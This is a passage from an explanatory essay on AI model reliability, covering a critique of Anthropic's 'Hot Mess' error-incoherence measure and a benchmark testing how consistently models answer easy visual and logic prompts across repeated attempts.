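In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, LessWrong writer RobertM objects that error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, doesn't measure how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 makes hardly any errors, but nearly all of its error is variance. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of zero. RobertM also thinks Anthropic's paper overemphasizes the results in which larger models did worse. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell as model size increased in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

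Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, apologised for sloppy writing in its blog post and revised the post to clarify that the measure describes the make-up of errors, not their number. He stood by the paper's main findings that the link with reasoning length is robust and that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent. In the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, another member of the team conceded that the term "coherence" had confused readers and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

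RobertM's objection rules out using error-incoherence as a score for irrationality. Suppose a small model gives the same wrong answer to a hard question every time, and a larger model gives that answer half the time and the right one otherwise. The larger model makes half as many mistakes, but its error-incoherence is 50% rather than 0. Some of the rise in error-incoherence on the hardest questions may be this kind of progress.

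The measure also combines very different failures. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that at least three mechanisms contribute to it, each with its own remedy. Another commenter on RobertM's post noted that variation isn't always a fault, because the best strategy in many games is to be unpredictable. That matters little for the multiple-choice and coding tests, which had definite standards of success. Despite these limits, the results support Sohl-Dickstein's narrower claim that making a model larger doesn't reliably make its remaining mistakes more predictable.

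### Reliability on easy tasks

For current models, the best evidence comes from tasks that people find simple. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts in 136 families of four. The prompts in a family test the same skill with different names, wording or pictures. One prompt in the set asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

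The researchers, all at Google, gave each prompt six times to 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They estimated how often a model would be right on a single attempt, on all four attempts at one prompt, and on all 16 attempts at a family of prompts. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the chance that a model that failed a prompt once would also fail three more attempts at it.

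| Model | One attempt right | Four of four right | Sixteen of sixteen right | Three more failures after one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 41.6% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 52% |

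More capable models are much more reliable on these tasks, and newer versions have improved quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 attempts right in 49.7% of families, and Fable 5.2 did so in 73.7%. But small error rates still add up over repeated attempts. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but got all 16 right in an average of 85.8% of families.

If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it should get 16 attempts in a row right with a probability of 0.97^16, or about 61%. The real figure is higher because failures cluster in certain prompts, leaving other prompt families free of them.

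Gemini 4 Carbon's failures cluster mostly within individual prompts. It got 80.5% of families entirely right. The figure would have been about 49% if all its attempts were independent, and 77% if failures clustered within prompts but the four prompts in a family were independent of one another. Failing one prompt is therefore only a weak sign that a model will fail a similar one, whereas a model that lacked the skill altogether should fail the whole family.

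Different companies' models also tend to fail the same prompts. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three prompts had 11 wrong answers in total. Something about that variant must be difficult for language models in general, even though a human check had found it clear and logically equivalent to the others.

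Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely fail because they lack the ability, since they solved at least one prompt in practically every family. Psychologists would call these failures of performance, not competence. This conclusion is too generous, because it counts one success on any of a family's four versions as ability. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts, and allowing it four tries at a prompt raised this only to 97.9%. Its few failures almost all recur when it retries the same prompt, so it may well be unable to solve those prompts. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong six times out of six, and half from prompts it got right only some of the time.

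About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Such errors aren't irrational, whether a person or a machine makes them. Other errors look more like the ones from 2023. In 8% of wrong answers, the model overlooked what the prompt said and either solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Claude Fable 5.2, which sorted the errors for the researchers, also found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake in a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the response reached the correct result and then gave a different final answer, as Bard had done with the postage puzzle. Most of the 132 cases came from the smallest models.

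More reasoning made many models more reliable. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort increased its score for 16 correct attempts from 63.1% to 80.5%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's score rose from 35.3% to 67.6%. Carbon gained 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only three on vision. Extra thinking helps when a model can check its own steps, but it can't correct a misread picture. Some models, including Gemini 4 Neon, gained nothing. Reasoning had similarly uneven effects on whether models' choices fit a utility function.

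These scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one of their test models had failed. This selection probably affected the scores in the table less than readers might expect, because 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts.

People also made mistakes. Four people each answered the original prompt in every family, without calculators or other tools, and 90.8% of their answers were right. All four were right on 86 of the 136 prompts, or 63%. The best models got all four attempts at a prompt right more often than that, but the comparison is rough because it sets four different people against repeated attempts by one model. Nobody tested how consistent a single person would be across 16 attempts. The researchers had also dropped any prompt that fewer than three of the four people solved,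 which raises the human score.

Different tasks were difficult for people and models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well on counting objects, which was among the models' weakest tasks. A person may therefore underestimate a chatbot's logic after seeing it miscount coffee mugs, or rely too much on its reading of a picture after seeing it solve a hard proof.

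Agents that take many steps have more chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without an error about 90% of the time, and 1,000 steps about 37% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues found in 2026 that agents' consistency from one run to the next had improved more slowly than their accuracy (cited in Kelly and colleagues).
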